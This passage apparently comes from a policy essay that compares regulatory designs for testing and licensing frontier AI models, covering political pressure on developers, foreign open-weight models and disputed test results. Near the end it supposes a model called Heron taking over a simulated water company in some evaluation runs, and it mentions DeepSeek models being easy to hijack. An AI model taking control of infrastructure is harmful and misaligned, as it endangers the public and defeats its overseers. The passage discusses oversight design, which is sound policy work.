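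None of them would catch a danger that appears only after release. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that used several copies of a language model to carry out long plans. No audit of the underlying model had tested for this, because nobody expected it.

### A developer out of favour

A combined body would give a company little protection from a president who wants to punish it because its chief executive has criticised him. The president would have to put pressure on only one person, the body's head, who could lower the threshold to cover the company's cheaper models, add a test the company is likely to fail, delay its licence or suspend a model already on sale.

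If a separate body issued licenses, a president who wanted to block a model would need more help. If the testing laboratory published a passing report, the licensing authority would have to approve the model or openly break the law. This protection is weak if the president can dismiss the heads of both bodies, and it disappears if the report is classified.

Private testers protect the AI company best. Assigning them by lottery keeps the president from choosing a hostile one, and their staff don't work for him. He could still threaten to revoke their licences, so a court or tribunal would have to review any revocation.

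All three designs leave the emergency power under political control, or close to it, which is how the government was able to act against Fable 5. Moving the supervisor to another department would not change that. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the body in Bessent's plan would answer to the SEC. The Commerce Department could still have used export law to send its June letter. Only limits on the emergency power, such as early court review, would have helped Anthropic.

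### A foreign open-weight model

None of the designs would stop a Chinese company from publishing the parameters of a powerful model without showing it to any American tester, because the company doesn't need American permission to put a file on the internet. Hassabis wants his rules to cover frontier models from every country, open or closed, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part.

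A government laboratory can download an open-weight model and test it the same day without anyone's agreement. CAISI has done this with DeepSeek's models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says CAISI's tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack than similar American models. The same DeepSeek models fell below the compute threshold in California's law, so a public tester should be free to examine models that the law doesn't cover.

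The private design fails this case most completely. The foreign developer hasn't hired a tester and isn't in the lottery, so no private firm is paid or required to test the model. The regulator could pay a firm from a central fund, but somebody would first have to notice that the model needed testing.

After a bad result, the combined body or the separate licensor could bar American cloud companies from offering the model, though downloaded copies would remain in use. Nguyen distinguishes measuring what a model can do from controlling how it spreads, and expects a FINRA-style body to inform the second task but not solve it. A public warning would still give hospitals and power companies time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. The foreign release would also weaken the case for holding back an American model with the same abilities, since criminals could already use the foreign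 one.

### A developer that disputes the test

If a developer says that the laboratory's test is wrong, the combined body cannot judge the complaint independently, because the people who wrote and ran the test work for the person who decides it. The body could give the appeal to separate staff, but they would have the same director and probably the same data.

A separate licensor has no test to defend, but it may not know enough to disagree with the laboratory, so it would probably accept the laboratory's answer. This design also fails unless the licensor can send the dispute to a technical tribunal or a second laboratory.

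The private design handles the dispute best, because other qualified testers already exist. The regulator would have to choose the second tester; otherwise, the developer could keep complaining until it found a lenient one. This advantage disappears if the test is classified and only one firm has cleared staff.

A second test may not settle the matter either. Suppose Heron took over the simulated water company in three of 40 runs at the first laboratory and in none of 40 at the second. Chance alone could explain the difference. If Heron had the same chance of success in both laboratories and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would fall in the first laboratory's runs about one time in eight. The sensible order would require more runs and block the riskiest uses until they were finished.
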